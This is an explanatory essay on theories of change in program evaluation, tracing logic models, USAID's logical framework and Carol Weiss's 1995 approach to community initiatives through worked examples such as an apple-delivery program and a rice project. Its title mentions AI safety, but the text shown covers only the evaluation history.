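# Theory of Change: From Program Evaluation to Effective Altruism and AI Safety Strategy

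## What a theory of change is and how it differs from a logic model

A theory of change is an explicit account of how activities lead, through intermediate results, to a final goal, and of the assumptions behind each step. Charities, government departments, aid agencies and foundations write them to plan their work, to choose what to measure and to show funders why their money should do good. They range from a single paragraph to a large diagram of boxes and arrows. *Theory of Change* (Rogers, 2014), a guide for UNICEF staff, applies the term to anything from a single event to a whole organisation's strategy.

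The tool comes from program evaluation, the field that studies whether social programs work. By the 1970s, aid agencies were using a related tool, a matrix called the logical framework. A 1995 paper by the American evaluator Carol Weiss did much to spread the name "theory of change." People in the effective altruism movement, who try to find out where money and effort do the most good, now also use theories of change, as do researchers who work on AI safety and governance.

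### The parts of a chain

Evaluators usually sort a program into inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. The standard definitions come from the OECD, and their use has spread well beyond foreign aid. A recent edition is the *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), which the OECD co-published with the Islamic Development Bank. Inputs are the resources a program uses, including money, staff, materials and community contributions. Activities are the actions that turn inputs into outputs. Outputs are the resulting goods and services, which can include new knowledge or skills. The team running the program controls them. Outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of the outputs, often changes in how people or institutions behave. Impact is the ultimate or longer-term effect, wanted or unwanted.

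An assumption is a condition that must hold for one step to produce the next. Rogers adds that such conditions are outside the control of the people running the program. An indicator is something observable that evaluators measure to judge whether a step has happened. OECD/IsDB warn that an indicator is only ever approximate, even when measured accurately.

In *Purposeful Program Theory*, a handbook for evaluators, Funnell and Rogers (2011) illustrate these ideas with an imaginary program called An Apple a Day. Based on the proverb, it delivers seven apples a week to each participant in the hope of improving their health. The crudest way to evaluate it is to draw one box for the program and one for improved health, and to measure only the health outcome. Evaluators call this a black box evaluation because it doesn't examine what happens in between.

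A logic model is a one-page diagram or table that lists a program's inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact in order. In the table below, the two left-hand columns are a logic model of the apple program, and the two right-hand columns turn it into a theory of change that assumes apples work by supplying vitamin C.

| Part | What happens | Why the next step should follow | What has to hold |
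|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Apples, delivery staff, people in poor health | Staff can bring fruit to people who lack it | A steady supply of apples |
| Activity | Staff deliver seven apples a week to each participant | Delivery removes the cost of fruit and the trip to the shop | The apples arrive ripe and of a decent size |
| Output | Participants have fresh fruit at home | People eat fruit that is within reach | Participants like apples and do not give them away |
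| Outcome | Participants eat the apples | Their vitamin C levels rise, and a shortage was harming them | Their diet was short of vitamin C, and an apple a day supplies enough |
| Impact | Health improves | | The illnesses in question come from poor diet and not from infection |

### What the arrows leave out

The left-hand columns include the claim that eating the apples matters, which rules out the possibility that participants got healthier from chatting with the person at the door or from the exercise of playing with the apples. But in their opening chapter, *The Essence of Program Theory*, Funnell and Rogers call a model at this level "not much of a theory". It doesn't explain why delivering the apples should lead participants to eat them, or why eating them should improve their health.

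The gap matters because several explanations fit the same logic model. The benefit may come from vitamin C, or from quercetin, a chemical in apple skin that some studies have linked to the prevention of cancer and heart disease. Or people may get healthier mainly because they eat apples in place of doughnuts and potato chips. Now suppose the program moves to a country where apples are expensive. If vitamin C is the mechanism, another fresh fruit will do. If it is quercetin, apple juice is useless, but red onions might work. If people benefit from eating fewer doughnuts and chips, any cheap low-calorie snack could work, and the evaluator should have been recording what people stopped eating. A program manager with only the logic model can copy the program exactly but cannot tell which substitute would work.

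A theory of change states the conditions a program needs as well as the mechanism by which it works. *Theories of Change and Logic Models* (Clark and Anderson, 2004), a presentation to American evaluators, uses the example of an after-school reading program. A logic model would list the program as an activity, attendance perhaps as an intermediate outcome, and better reading scores as the result. The theory of change adds that scores will rise only if students attend at least three days a week for at least 60 days and the curriculum is built around literacy and a love of reading, which is a claim someone could test and find false. John Mayne, a Canadian specialist in public-sector performance, makes the same distinction in *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 ILAC brief for evaluators of agricultural research. He writes that typical logic models concentrate on the boxes in the diagram, while a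 theory of change has to spell out what conditions must exist for A to lead to B, and what could prevent it.

Clark and Anderson both worked for organisations that promoted theories of change, and their comparison is a little harsh on logic models. A careful person could write "three days a week for 60 days" next to an arrow in a logic model. The two formats differ in what they require their author to write down. Clark and Anderson also admit that a theory of change takes a lot of work. They advise doing the thinking first, at a scale the organisation can manage, and then using a logic model to summarise it for boards and funders.

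### Badly carried out, or a bad idea

Suppose the evaluators compare participants with people on a waiting list and find no difference in health. Perhaps apples do not improve health, but the apples may instead have rotted in a depot or been thrown away after delivery. Evaluators have distinguished these cases since at least Edward Suchman's 1967 work. They call it implementation failure when the program did not happen as planned, and theory failure when it did but the idea behind it was mistaken.

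With data on each link, an evaluator can tell which it was. Funnell and Rogers set out the possible patterns for the vitamin C version:

| Apples delivered | Apples eaten | Vitamin C up | Health better | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Implementation failure |
| Yes | No | No | No | Participants did not take it up |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Theory failure at an early link |
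| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Theory failure at a later link |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent with the theory |
| Yes | Yes | In some cases | In some cases | The theory holds only in some contexts |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Something other than vitamin C did the work |

The remedies differ. Rogers describes a program that trains officials to write new policies. If the sessions were dull or the trainers lacked credibility, better sessions are a sensible recommendation. If the training went well but no policy followed because powerful organisations opposed it, the whole strategy needs rethinking, since lack of skill was not the obstacle. The table's readings are less clear-cut than they look, though. If people receive the apples but don't eat them, the delivery staff did their job and the program was wrong about how people change their habits. A failure at the vitamin C link might only mean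 that the dose was too small.

Weiss called the two sides implementation theory and programmatic theory, and the essay *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* quotes her 1997 definitions. Implementation theory covers how staff carry out the program, on the assumption that the results will follow if they do so as planned, with enough quality and intensity. Programmatic theory, now more often called program theory, covers the mechanisms between the service and the result, especially how participants respond. An evaluator can test the implementation theory of An Apple a Day by tracking deliveries, but testing its program theory requires blood samples and food diaries, which helps explain why fewer evaluations do it.

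The philosopher and evaluator Michael Scriven defended black box evaluation, which measures a program's results without examining how it produces them. The essay's author agrees with him that a buyer comparing two cars can find out which performs better without opening the hood. Black box evaluation seems right when the only decision is whether to take the program as it stands, but it is not enough once someone wants to trim the program, expand it or move it elsewhere. The same author reports evaluations in which participants gained most from parts that the designers had thought unimportant, while the centrepiece did nothing. Expanding the centrepiece of such a program would waste money, even if the overall results were good.

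### What would have happened anyway

Even if every answer is yes, the results are only "consistent with" the theory, because health might have improved for other reasons. Evaluators have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the activity being evaluated, because nobody can observe it.

Suppose that 45 of every 100 participants were in good health at the start and 60 of every 100 were a year later, a gain of 15. Over the same year, the number in good health among people on the waiting list rose from 45 to 55 of every 100, perhaps because a clinic opened in town. If the two groups were alike at the start, the participants' gain would have been 10 without the program, and the apples account for the other five.

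That last claim is an attribution, which assigns a result, or a measured share of it, to one actor. Attribution does not require the program to be the only cause, as OECD/IsDB point out, but it does require some way of separating the program's effect from everything else. Contribution is a more modest claim that the program was one of the causes, without specifying how much it contributed.

The modest claim is sometimes the only one available, and occasionally the only one that makes sense. Suppose the apples help only those participants whom a visiting nurse also persuades to eat them. Removing either the apples or the nurse would eliminate the gain of five. An evaluator could truthfully credit each with five, but adding those credits gives ten, twice the actual gain. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* page uses the term "causal package" for a combination of factors, including the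 program, that together produce the change.

Often there is no waiting list either. If the whole town gets apples at once, the evaluator has nobody to compare it with. For such cases Mayne proposed contribution analysis, in which much of the argument rests on the theory of change itself. The evaluator checks that the theory is plausible, that the activities took place, that the expected chain of results occurred, and that other influences either made little difference or are accounted for. For the apples, that means showing that people ate them, that vitamin C rose, that health improved afterwards, and that the new clinic does not explain all of the improvement.

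Evidence for a program's contribution tends to get scarcer further along the chain of results. The ILAC brief distinguishes results that a program controls directly (the apples on the doorstep), results it influences directly through contact with people (whether they eat them), and results it influences only indirectly, among many other forces (their health a year later). A contribution story is only as strong as its least certain unchecked link. Mayne allows an evaluator to stop early where past research has settled the later links. For example, a vaccination program can count vaccinations and assume immunity. In the apple example, no such research links apples to health, so counting deliveries would prove very little.

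### Disputed definitions

Practitioners disagree about what "theory of change" and "logic model" mean. Clark and Anderson told their audience in 2004 that the literature had clearly defined neither term, and that grantees were suffering from their funders' confusion. *Logic Models vs Theories of Change* (Sharp, 2025) distinguishes the two, but the Community Tool Box, a guide for local organisers from the University of Kansas, lists "theory of change" as another name for a logic model. *Theory of Change and logic model guidance* (2022), from EEF, a funder of education trials in England, presents the logic model as a picture of the theory of change, including its causal mechanisms. Rogers uses "theory of change" broadly enough to include a simple results chain, a row of boxes running from inputs to impact.

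Some writers disagree about what a theory of change covers, not just what to call it. Funnell and Rogers treat it as one half of a program theory. It covers the process by which people or communities change, and a separate "theory of action" covers what the program does to start that process. Vitamin C would be part of the theory of change and the delivery van part of the theory of action. In an interview with the Harvard Family Research Project, Anderson distinguishes a theory of change from a logic model by scale. A theory of change maps everything that must be in place to reach a community's goal, including things no single program can supply, and a logic model shows how one program will produce one piece of it. An Apple a Day would be one entry on a map that also included clinics, wages and clean water.

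It is more useful to judge a document by its content than by whether it is called a theory of change or a logic model. If it explains why each step should lead to the next, and under what conditions, readers can find and correct its mistakes more easily than they could in a list of boxes. The explanations can still be poor. Weiss complained in 1997 that many of the theories evaluators worked with were "elementary, simplistic, partial, or even outright wrong". Funnell and Rogers, who advocate the method, warn that a bad theory of change can shift staff's attention from what is important to what is easy to measure.

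Delivering apples is an easy case because someone can count the apples, ask who ate them and test for vitamin C. The links also work much the same way on every street, nobody is trying to stop the deliveries, and people on a waiting list can serve as a comparison group. People have since drawn the same kind of chain for campaigns to change laws, research whose results nobody can foresee, and dangers that have not yet arrived. Few of these conditions hold there. What must we believe about the world for such a chain to be a good guide?

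## Logical frameworks and the first program theories, 1967 to 1994

In 1967 the US Congress began writing evaluation requirements into its antipoverty laws, and many other federal programs soon had them too. According to University of Wisconsin Extension's *Background Information on Logic Models*, evaluators were often told to measure the impact of programs that had vague goals, were not being run in a way that could produce the expected results, or did not exist at all.

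Foreign aid projects had the same problem. In *Logical Frameworks*, the development scholar Des Gasper (2000) repeats an example from the British aid ministry, a project whose objective was "to send three fisheries experts to country X to promote fishery development". An evaluator could confirm that the experts were sent, but not whether the project worked, because the objective didn't specify what they would do there or how to recognise a developed fishery.

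### The first program theories

In *Evaluative Research* (1967), Edward Suchman separated implementation failure from theory failure. He also argued that evaluations matter for science as well as for budgets, because a program applies some theory from its field, and its success or failure is evidence for or against that theory.

To use that evidence, an evaluator has to know what the theory is. Weiss took this up in her 1972 book *Evaluation Research*. In her 1997 history of the idea, which Rogers (2007) revisits in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, Weiss reports finding no earlier discussion of how to base an evaluation on a program's theory. Her example was a program in which teachers visit pupils' homes to improve their reading. She drew a diagram of several ways the visits might lead to better reading scores. Teachers might come to understand the home culture and teach in terms pupils find comfortable.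 Parents might learn what the school expects, and then help with homework or insist on attendance. Or the visit might uncover a health or emotional problem that is holding the child back, and lead to a referral. Weiss called the diagram a "process model" and urged evaluators to collect data on its links.

Claude Bennett wrote *Analyzing Impacts of Extension Programs* (1976), a guide for Cooperative Extension, the American service that brings university research to farmers and households. It arranges the evidence about a program in seven levels: inputs; activities; people's involvement; their reactions; changes in their knowledge, attitudes, skills or aspirations; changes in practice; and end results. If Extension runs a workshop on soil testing, an attendance sheet and a satisfaction form provide evidence only up to the fourth level. The evaluator would still have to find out whether the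 farmers learned the technique, whether they used it, and whether their harvests improved. The hierarchy is a good guard against presenting participants' approval as impact. But like a bare logic model, it doesn't explain why a farmer who has learned to test soil would go on to do it.

Joseph Wholey proposed doing an evaluability assessment before evaluating a program. The evaluator examines the reasoning that connects the program's inputs to its desired outcomes and judges whether the program has a reasonable chance of reaching its goals. A formal study is less likely to be useful if the objectives are unclear, no testable assumptions connect the parts, or the program has too little money and effort behind it. The three fisheries experts would have failed the assessment because their objectives were unclear. University of Wisconsin Extension notes that Wholey's 1979 book *Evaluation: Promise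 and Performance* is usually credited with the first published use of "logic model".

From 1980, Huey-Tsyh Chen and Peter Rossi argued for theory-driven evaluation in place of black box studies. They set a higher standard than Weiss or Wholey had, arguing that a program's theory should come from social science and not from premises that sounded logical to its staff. Rogers gives the example of health campaigns, many of which assume that better knowledge changes people's attitudes and that new attitudes change their behaviour. Research has discredited this theory, even though it sounds logical.

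Chen later distinguished causal theory, which explains how a program works, from normative theory, which specifies the goals and outcomes it should pursue. Most writers after him adopted only the causal theory.

Practice lagged behind theory. A 1987 evaluation covered a program to reduce disorder in schools that was supposedly built on principles of organisation development, but Weiss found that the published study did not examine the organisation development at all. The evaluator Daniel Stufflebeam later objected that theory-based evaluation is usually not feasible to do properly, and that failed attempts can do harm. His objection about feasibility has some force against Chen and Rossi's version, since few evaluators have time to develop and test a social science theory for each program, but less against Weiss's, which only requires someone to write down the links and examine them.

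### The logical framework

The aid agencies' version had different origins. In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID, or AID in its own papers) hired consultants to examine how it evaluated projects. Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), a guide for managers, describes three problems they found. Plans were vague. Managers had to justify projects by their ultimate benefits, but they knew how much lay outside their control and so accepted responsibility for no results. Evaluators had no agreed targets, so they judged projects by their own ideas of good and bad, and their reports caused arguments.

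The consultants' remedy was a one-page matrix called the logical framework, or logframe. They credited the scientific method and the management of early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine as its sources. Their guide cites neither Suchman nor Weiss, which suggests that the two lines of work began separately. University of Wisconsin Extension later drew on both for the logic model it has developed since 1995, naming Bennett's hierarchy and the USAID matrix as sources.

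The matrix has four rows and four columns. Its "goal" is roughly the impact in the results chain, and its "purpose" is the main outcome. The matrix below is condensed from an example by the consultants, a project for small rice farmers. The units are Thai, and seven rai is a little over one hectare.

| Narrative summary | Objectively verifiable indicators | Means of verification | Important assumptions |
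|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: small farmers in the Northeastern Region earn more | Small farmers' average income rises from 70 to 110 baht a year between 1976 and 1978 | Sales and price figures, tax figures, reports from agricultural extension agents | For the long-term value of the gains: inflation stays within 12% a year; farmers can find goods to spend the money on; they have protection from unscrupulous merchants |
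| Purpose: small farmers grow more rice | 30,000 farmers with seven rai or less raise yields by 50% between October 1976 and October 1978, with no loss of quality | Harvest records, agents' surveys, expert review | The rice price stays above a set floor; the market absorbs the extra rice; none spoils in storage |
| Outputs: a seed and fertiliser distribution system, trained farmers, a credit system | Ten distribution centres and 35,000 trained farmers by December 1978; 98% of trainees use the new techniques; 25,000 small farmers have loans | Project records, agents' reports, spot checks | Agents supervise fertiliser use correctly; ten inches of rain fall between May and October; soya seed prices stay at 1976 levels, so that farmers do not switch crops |
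| Inputs: design the system, build stores, recruit and train farmers, hire a credit specialist | Staff time and money for each activity | Records of the project manager and subcontractors | Farmers are willing to try new methods; fertiliser prices stay below a set limit; the project can recruit 150 agents locally |

The logic runs upward from the bottom row, and each row, together with its assumptions, should be sufficient for the row above. If staff carry out the activities, and if farmers are willing, fertiliser is affordable and agents are available locally, then farmers will have seed, training and credit. If they have these, and if the agents do their job, the rain comes and the farmers do not switch to soya, then they will grow more rice. If they grow more rice, and if the price holds, the market can absorb the harvest and none of it rots, then they will earn more.

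Getting from the inputs to the goal depends on nine assumptions. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all nine would hold about 39% of the time. The consultants warn that several assumptions of middling probability make a project risky, though they give no formula for combining the probabilities. They also explain what to do about a weak assumption. For example, if climate records show that too little rain fell in June and July in eight of the past 20 years, the planners can add irrigation, look for another project to provide it, lower the yield target, or drop the project and free the money for something else.

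The distinction between outputs and purpose also determines what the manager is responsible for. The manager must produce the outputs, which the consultants call the "manageable interest", but only has to do what a reasonable person would to achieve the purpose. Practical Concepts Incorporated compares the matrix to a contract, with the outputs as the deliverables. The assumptions work like a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when outside events make performance impossible.

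Even the consultants' own example contains mistakes. The distribution centres and the training are due by December 1978, but the higher yields they are meant to produce are due by October. The manager is also responsible for 98% of trainees using the new techniques, though the farmers decide whether to use them. Gasper reports that users constantly confused outputs with purposes, and that managers of development projects rarely have full control even over their outputs.

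### Neglected assumptions and frozen plans

USAID tried out the matrix in 1970. MacArthur's sympathetic review, *The Logical Framework* (1993), records that the agency required it for technical assistance projects from 1971 and for all types of foreign assistance from 1974. Canada's aid agency decided in 1975 to apply it worldwide, and the German and British agencies followed in the 1980s. By 2000 nearly all aid funders used some version, and most made it compulsory.

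Problems appeared early. MacArthur cites a 1984 internal AID review of 263 project evaluations, which found that in many cases the original assumptions had stopped being relevant after a few years and nobody had changed them. Staff often filled in the matrix only after designing the project. They also squeezed too many steps into its four rows, which people at the agency called "jamming".

Gasper thinks the assumptions column may be the most important one, though it sits at the edge of the page. Most users reached it last, tired from working through the indicators. Some wrote "proper implementation" there, some restated the project's own hypotheses, and some wrote nothing. He suspects that some also neglected it deliberately, since an agency in a hurry to spend its budget, or staff whose jobs depended on a project, had little reason to list the ways it could fail. Where the economy was in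 decline and trained staff kept leaving, an honest list might have overwhelmed the rest of the page.

He calls the other main failing "lock-frame". Once a funder had approved the matrix, it became the binding description of the project, and staff stopped updating it. The soya assumption in the rice project suggests how this can do harm. If soya seed became cheap and farmers switched because soya paid better, the project would miss its purpose even though the farmers' incomes, which are its goal, went up. A manager who treats the matrix as a contract would count that as a failure and might try to stop farmers from switching.

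Defenders of the logframe blamed its users. In a 1987 AID paper, Solem found the tool itself good and attributed its problems to misapplication. MacArthur adds that some critics want things from the matrix that it was not designed to provide. AID acknowledged in its 1980 training material that a logframe cannot show that a project is the most effective way to reach its goal, and that it gives no guidance on fair incomes or the environment. Its designers also meant it to change, since they told managers to monitor the assumptions regularly and act when one failed. USAID's 1973 supplement, *The Logical Framework: Modifications Based on Experience*, offered optional changes to the format, including an extra column for verifying assumptions, but most early users kept to the standard sixteen boxes.

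British experience supports the defenders. Officials there came to accept that a project might have several successive logframes on file, so staff can revise a plan when their agency expects them to. The German record is less encouraging. From 1983 the aid agency GTZ tried to stop people filling in the matrix after the fact by having them first analyse the problem as a group, in workshops with a moderator. Yet Gasper found from GTZ's own accounts that staff still treated the finished matrix as a blueprint, because they feared appearing to have made a mistake and did not want to seek new approvals.

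Gasper answers the defenders in their own terms by treating the introduction of the logframe as a project, one that assumes the organisation has the time, skill and willingness to do careful analysis. Where that assumption fails, he argues, more training won't solve the problem. This seems right, though it is a better argument against making the matrix compulsory than against using it. Gasper thinks the matrix can help with planning, and even with appraising small, straightforward projects.

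### What the matrix took for granted

Careful use would not solve every problem with the matrix. It has an indicator for every level, and Practical Concepts Incorporated advises that if nobody can measure success, "we should question the reasonableness of executing the project". That advice is sensible for a rice project, but after a civil war the central task may be rebuilding trust, which conventional indicators measure poorly. An indicator can also be easy to find but almost useless to an evaluator. Gasper describes a USAID manpower-planning project in Jamaica that used national unemployment figures as the indicator for its goal, although forces much stronger than the project affected those figures.

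The goal also had to stay fixed. Agencies generally wanted one goal and one purpose per project for clarity, but many projects try both to deliver services now and to build lasting institutions, and these aims can compete for the same staff and money. The people involved also don't always agree on what they want. Some organisations in poorer countries kept one set of goals for themselves and another for their funders. At a 1997 conference, a Jamaican participant recalled the quiet rage of a group whom a donor had herded into a hall to fill in a ready-made matrix as a condition of funding.

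Finally, a logical framework required someone to be in charge. In the consultants' design, a program manager's output becomes the purpose of a project manager one level down, and so on through the hierarchy. People outside the hierarchy appear only as assumptions, if at all. MacArthur observes that no logframe is neutral, because donors, governments and farmers would each list the others' behaviour as the uncertain part. Canada's guide even listed the host country's own contributions as assumptions rather than inputs. The navy could give orders in the Polaris program, which produced a submarine, but nobody can give orders to all of the dozen organisations at work in a poor neighbourhood. Weiss proposed theories of change in 1995 for community programs of this kind.

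## Carol Weiss and the evaluation of community programs, 1995

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American foundations began to fund a new kind of antipoverty program, the comprehensive community initiative. Each one tried to improve a single poor neighbourhood's social services, health care, schools, housing and economy at once. Residents helped run it alongside officials, business people and service providers. HUD, the US housing department, published an estimate that 40 to 50 of these initiatives started within about a decade.

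The foundations wanted to know whether the initiatives worked, and their evaluators were struggling to tell them. In 1992 the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit policy forum, set up a roundtable where funders, program directors, evaluators and residents could work on shared problems. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, a chapter in the roundtable's 1995 book on evaluation, Weiss proposed testing the theories of change behind the initiatives. According to *TOC Origins*, a history on a website the roundtable helped run, Weiss popularised the term. In the 1997 article that Rogers later revisited, Weiss admitted that she had expected the book to be obscure.

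### Why the usual methods failed

A standard evaluation randomly assigns people to a program or a control group. When a program serves a whole neighbourhood, nobody there is left to form a control group. Evaluators can look for a similar neighbourhood to compare it with, but good matches are extremely hard to find, according to *Building Knowledge about Community Change* (Auspos and Kubisch, 2004), the roundtable's review of 15 years of evaluations.

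The initiatives also had no fixed treatment to test. An initiative might open a clinic, install street lights, train residents for jobs and lobby the school board, then change its plans as it learned more. If crime fell, an evaluator who had only the crime figures could not tell which of these efforts had helped.

Many evaluators relied on public statistics such as school attendance, infant mortality and unemployment. Weiss called these figures "sticky" because they cover everyone in an area, while an initiative reaches only some of them. If a job program trains 300 of a neighbourhood's 5,000 working-age adults and raises their employment rate by six percentage points, 18 more people have jobs, but the neighbourhood's rate rises by less than 0.4 points. One factory closure could cancel that gain. Official figures also rarely followed neighbourhood boundaries, nobody knew how many years the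 effects would take to appear, and some people worried that staff would work on whatever the indicators measured.

In a 1998 progress report for the roundtable, *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, Connell and Kubisch write that evaluators could record what staff did and mostly give up on measuring effects, force the initiative into a design that didn't suit it, or wait until it was mature. The roundtable wanted a method that would estimate the effects and explain how they came about.

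### Fifteen steps to a steady job

Weiss took for granted that every social program rests on a theory, whether or not anyone has written it down. She wanted evaluators to set out that theory in as much detail as possible and then collect data to see which of its assumptions held. She cited other evaluators, including Chen and Rossi, and her own 1972 book, but none of the aid agencies' guides to the logical framework.

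Her example is a program that teaches disadvantaged young people job skills and habits, such as dressing appropriately and arriving on time, to help them get work. She broke its theory into 15 steps. The right-hand column shows who or what each step mainly depends on.

| | Step | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training for attractive occupations is available in accessible places | Program |
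| 2 | News of it reaches the young people it is for | Program |
| 3 | They sign up | Young people |
| 4 | They attend regularly | Young people |
| 5 | Those who need a stipend, and perhaps child care, get it | Program |
| 6 | Trainers teach marketable skills well | Program |
| 7 | Trainers attend regularly and give helpful, supportive advice | Program |
| 8 | Trainees learn the work habits and skills | Young people |
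| 9 | They take the values to heart and absorb the knowledge | Young people |
| 10 | They look for jobs | Young people |
| 11 | Jobs with adequate pay exist in the fields they trained for | Local economy |
| 12 | Employers hire them | Employers |
| 13 | They perform well | Young people |
| 14 | Employers support them | Employers |
| 15 | They stay, and become regular workers with good earnings | Young people |

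The program's staff control only five of the 15 steps, and Weiss reports problems throughout. Recruitment is difficult, and many trainees drop out or attend erratically. The teaching may be poor. Promised jobs fail to appear because the skills don't match the market or employers won't hire the trainees. Many of those hired soon leave.

A person can drop out at any of eight steps: signing up, attending, learning, taking the lessons to heart, looking for work, getting hired, performing well and staying. If four in five people get past each step, only 17 of every 100 who hear about the program end up in steady jobs, and some of those 17 would have found work anyway.

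Weiss writes that in the best cases, employment was perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants than among nonparticipants. Policymakers hailed one program, San Diego's Saturation Work Initiative Model, as a great success because about 6 percent more of its participants than of its control group had jobs after two years. Some of that difference had faded by the fifth year.

The San Diego program differed from her example. According to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment programs, it served parents on welfare and sent them to education or training only if a job search workshop and three months of unpaid work had not led to a job. The fading is also hard to interpret. Among the single parents in the study, Pathways to Work gives employment rates of 35.6% for participants and 27.5% for the comparison group in the sixth quarter, but 32.3% and 32.0% in the twentieth. The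 gap closed more because employment rose in the comparison group than because it fell among participants. The comparison group began entering a similar statewide program in July 1988, which may explain part of the change. Pathways to Work reports that the gap in two-parent families narrowed from 4.8 percentage points to 2.2.

All 15 steps in Weiss's example rest on the assumption that young people are out of work because they lack skills and good work habits. She lists several rival explanations, including a shortage of decent entry-level jobs, a lack of transport or child care, and illegal work that pays more for less effort. Data on the steps can help distinguish between these explanations. If jobs are scarce, trainees will finish the course, look for work and find none. If transport is the problem, many will stop attending.

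### The case for testing the theory

Weiss gave four arguments for this kind of evaluation. One was that evaluators cannot study everything, and a written theory makes it easier to spend the budget on the doubtful links.

Weiss also hoped that evaluators could build on each other's findings by testing the assumptions that programs shared. Antipoverty programs since the early 1960s had relied on similar assumptions, but evaluators had used such different indicators, methods and follow-up periods that their results were very hard to combine.

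Her third argument is that asking staff to explain how a program is supposed to help can bring their disagreements into the open. In her example, a preschool teacher believes in unconditional affection, while a supervisor wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers and colours, so their efforts may cancel out. Some program developers told Weiss that they found this exercise as valuable as the evaluation's results.

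Finally, she thought such evaluations could influence policy. People explain poverty through stories, for instance that jobs have disappeared or that services make people dependent. Policies that contradict the prevailing stories get little support, so evidence about whether a story is true may matter more than a judgment of one program.

The argument about staff is the safest of the four, because staff can benefit from discussing the theory even if nobody tests it. But Weiss thought the approach became popular partly because it seemed to offer a way to show cause and effect where random assignment was impossible. If an evaluator could show each step happening in turn, the program would look like the cause of the result.

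In 1995 she had claimed only that tracking the steps makes this more plausible, and she warned against grandiose promises because so few large studies existed. Her caution was justified. In San Diego, more than a quarter of the single parents in the comparison group had jobs in the sixth quarter without the program. An evaluator there could have watched participants attend the workshop, look for work and find it, as the theory predicted, even though some of them might have found work anyway.

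### Half a million dollars a year

Weiss then read the planning documents of several community initiatives and drew out seven assumptions. The first was that about half a million dollars a year could make a significant difference to a community. In a neighbourhood of 10,000 people, that comes to $50 per person. The federal War on Poverty of the 1960s had spent far more.

So the money would have to work indirectly, and Weiss suggested four ways it might. Agencies that rarely have spare funds might agree to coordinate their services in return for a little extra. A board of prominent people might put pressure on them. Enterprising staff might seize opportunities, for example by pressing for more services after a school shooting. Or the initiative might pay for research that leads service workers to change their methods.

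These routes also have weak links. The last one works only if evidence can overcome habit, professional loyalty and political pressure. Coordination looked doubtful too, since every study Weiss knew of had found that changing the behaviour of agencies and their workers was extraordinarily difficult.

The other assumptions were that a program needs residents' involvement to work, that a neighbourhood is the right unit to work in, that action there is enough to reach the goals, that comprehensive services succeed where single ones fail, that social services can succeed whatever the state of the job market, and that helping adults benefits their children. Weiss considered some of these well supported and others contrary to past research, but she found the evidence on most of them inconclusive.

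The assumption about jobs matters because an initiative that trains residents without creating jobs may only move its graduates ahead of other applicants. An evaluator who compared participants with other people would record a gain for the participants, even though no more people were in work than before.

### What Weiss expected to go wrong

Weiss foresaw problems in working out a theory, measuring its steps, testing it and applying the findings elsewhere.

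Many practitioners work by intuition and would dislike analyzing their practice. Once they did, they might discover that they disagreed, and settling the disagreement could be painful. Publishing the result carried political risks, especially where racial tensions were high and even a well-meant assumption could give offence. Weiss still believed that agreement would eventually improve the programs.

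Even when people agreed on a program's theory, Weiss wanted it to allow for more than one chain of cause and effect. Counselling might help a young woman by giving her insight into her situation, providing a role model, teaching her practical things about jobs and money, or referring her to other help, and several of these may happen at once. Weiss advised evaluators to follow several routes and to abandon one only when the evidence showed that its effects had faded. An evaluator who tracked only the role-model route could find no effect and wrongly conclude that the counselling was useless.

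Some steps are also hard to measure. Attendance is easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether caseworkers now see themselves as their clients' advocates instead of enforcers of agency rules. Weiss suspected that some steps could not be quantified. She also wasn't sure that evaluators should rely on numbers alone, since qualitative work lets them revise their causal assumptions as events unfold. But sponsors tend to trust numbers more, so she recommended trying to construct measures of the key items.

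Weiss warned that people might state a theory too loosely for any result to count against it. Suppose an initiative's theory is that involving residents will strengthen the community. Its supporters could cite well-attended meetings as evidence of success, and angry ones as evidence that residents were speaking up. Weiss proposed stating what the theory does *not* mean or assume, as well as what it does. The planners could specify, for instance, that attendance does not count as evidence of success unless the board also shifts its spending towards the residents' priorities. This is especially necessary when a program has several routes to its goal, because its defenders can otherwise invent a new route whenever an old one fails.

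Even a theory that survived its test might not apply in another neighbourhood. An unmeasured local condition could have contributed to the success, and a program that copied the activities without that condition would fail.

### What the early trials found

By 1998 several initiatives were trying the approach. Milligan, Coulton and colleagues describe one such trial in *Implementing a Theories of Change Evaluation in the Cleveland Community Building Initiative*. Connell and Kubisch drew on interviews with people at initiatives in five places, including Cleveland. They wanted a theory to be plausible, doable and testable. They told planners to start with the long-term outcomes, work back through the interim outcomes to the first activities, and then check whether they had the resources. Working back from the goal in this way is called backward mapping.

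Participants could agree on a goal, such as higher graduation rates, and usually knew what they would do first, but they found the interim outcomes hardest to specify. When asked what they expected to be doing in the fifth year, they often answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you." Little research connected early changes to later ones, and naming a specific change to a school could mean moving money or laying people off.

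Connell and Kubisch also found that people within one initiative often held different theories. In their example, a funder considers agencies to be collaborating when they share staff and pool resources, while the director is satisfied if they refer more clients to each other. If the theory is vague, both can keep their own definitions of collaboration until they have to divide the money or choose what to measure.

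They proposed four tests for judging whether an initiative had worked. The planners must have set out a plausible theory in advance, staff must have carried out the activities to the expected standard, outcomes must then have changed by the predicted amounts, and no obvious change in the surroundings should account for the whole pattern. They conceded that these tests would probably not satisfy the most sceptical researchers, but argued that the initiatives aimed to transform neighbourhoods, and that the larger the change, the less an evaluator needs an airtight counterfactual.

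That seems right for a transformed neighbourhood. But Weiss's figures for job training gave little reason to expect changes that large, and ordinary fluctuations in a local economy can easily hide an effect of six percentage points.

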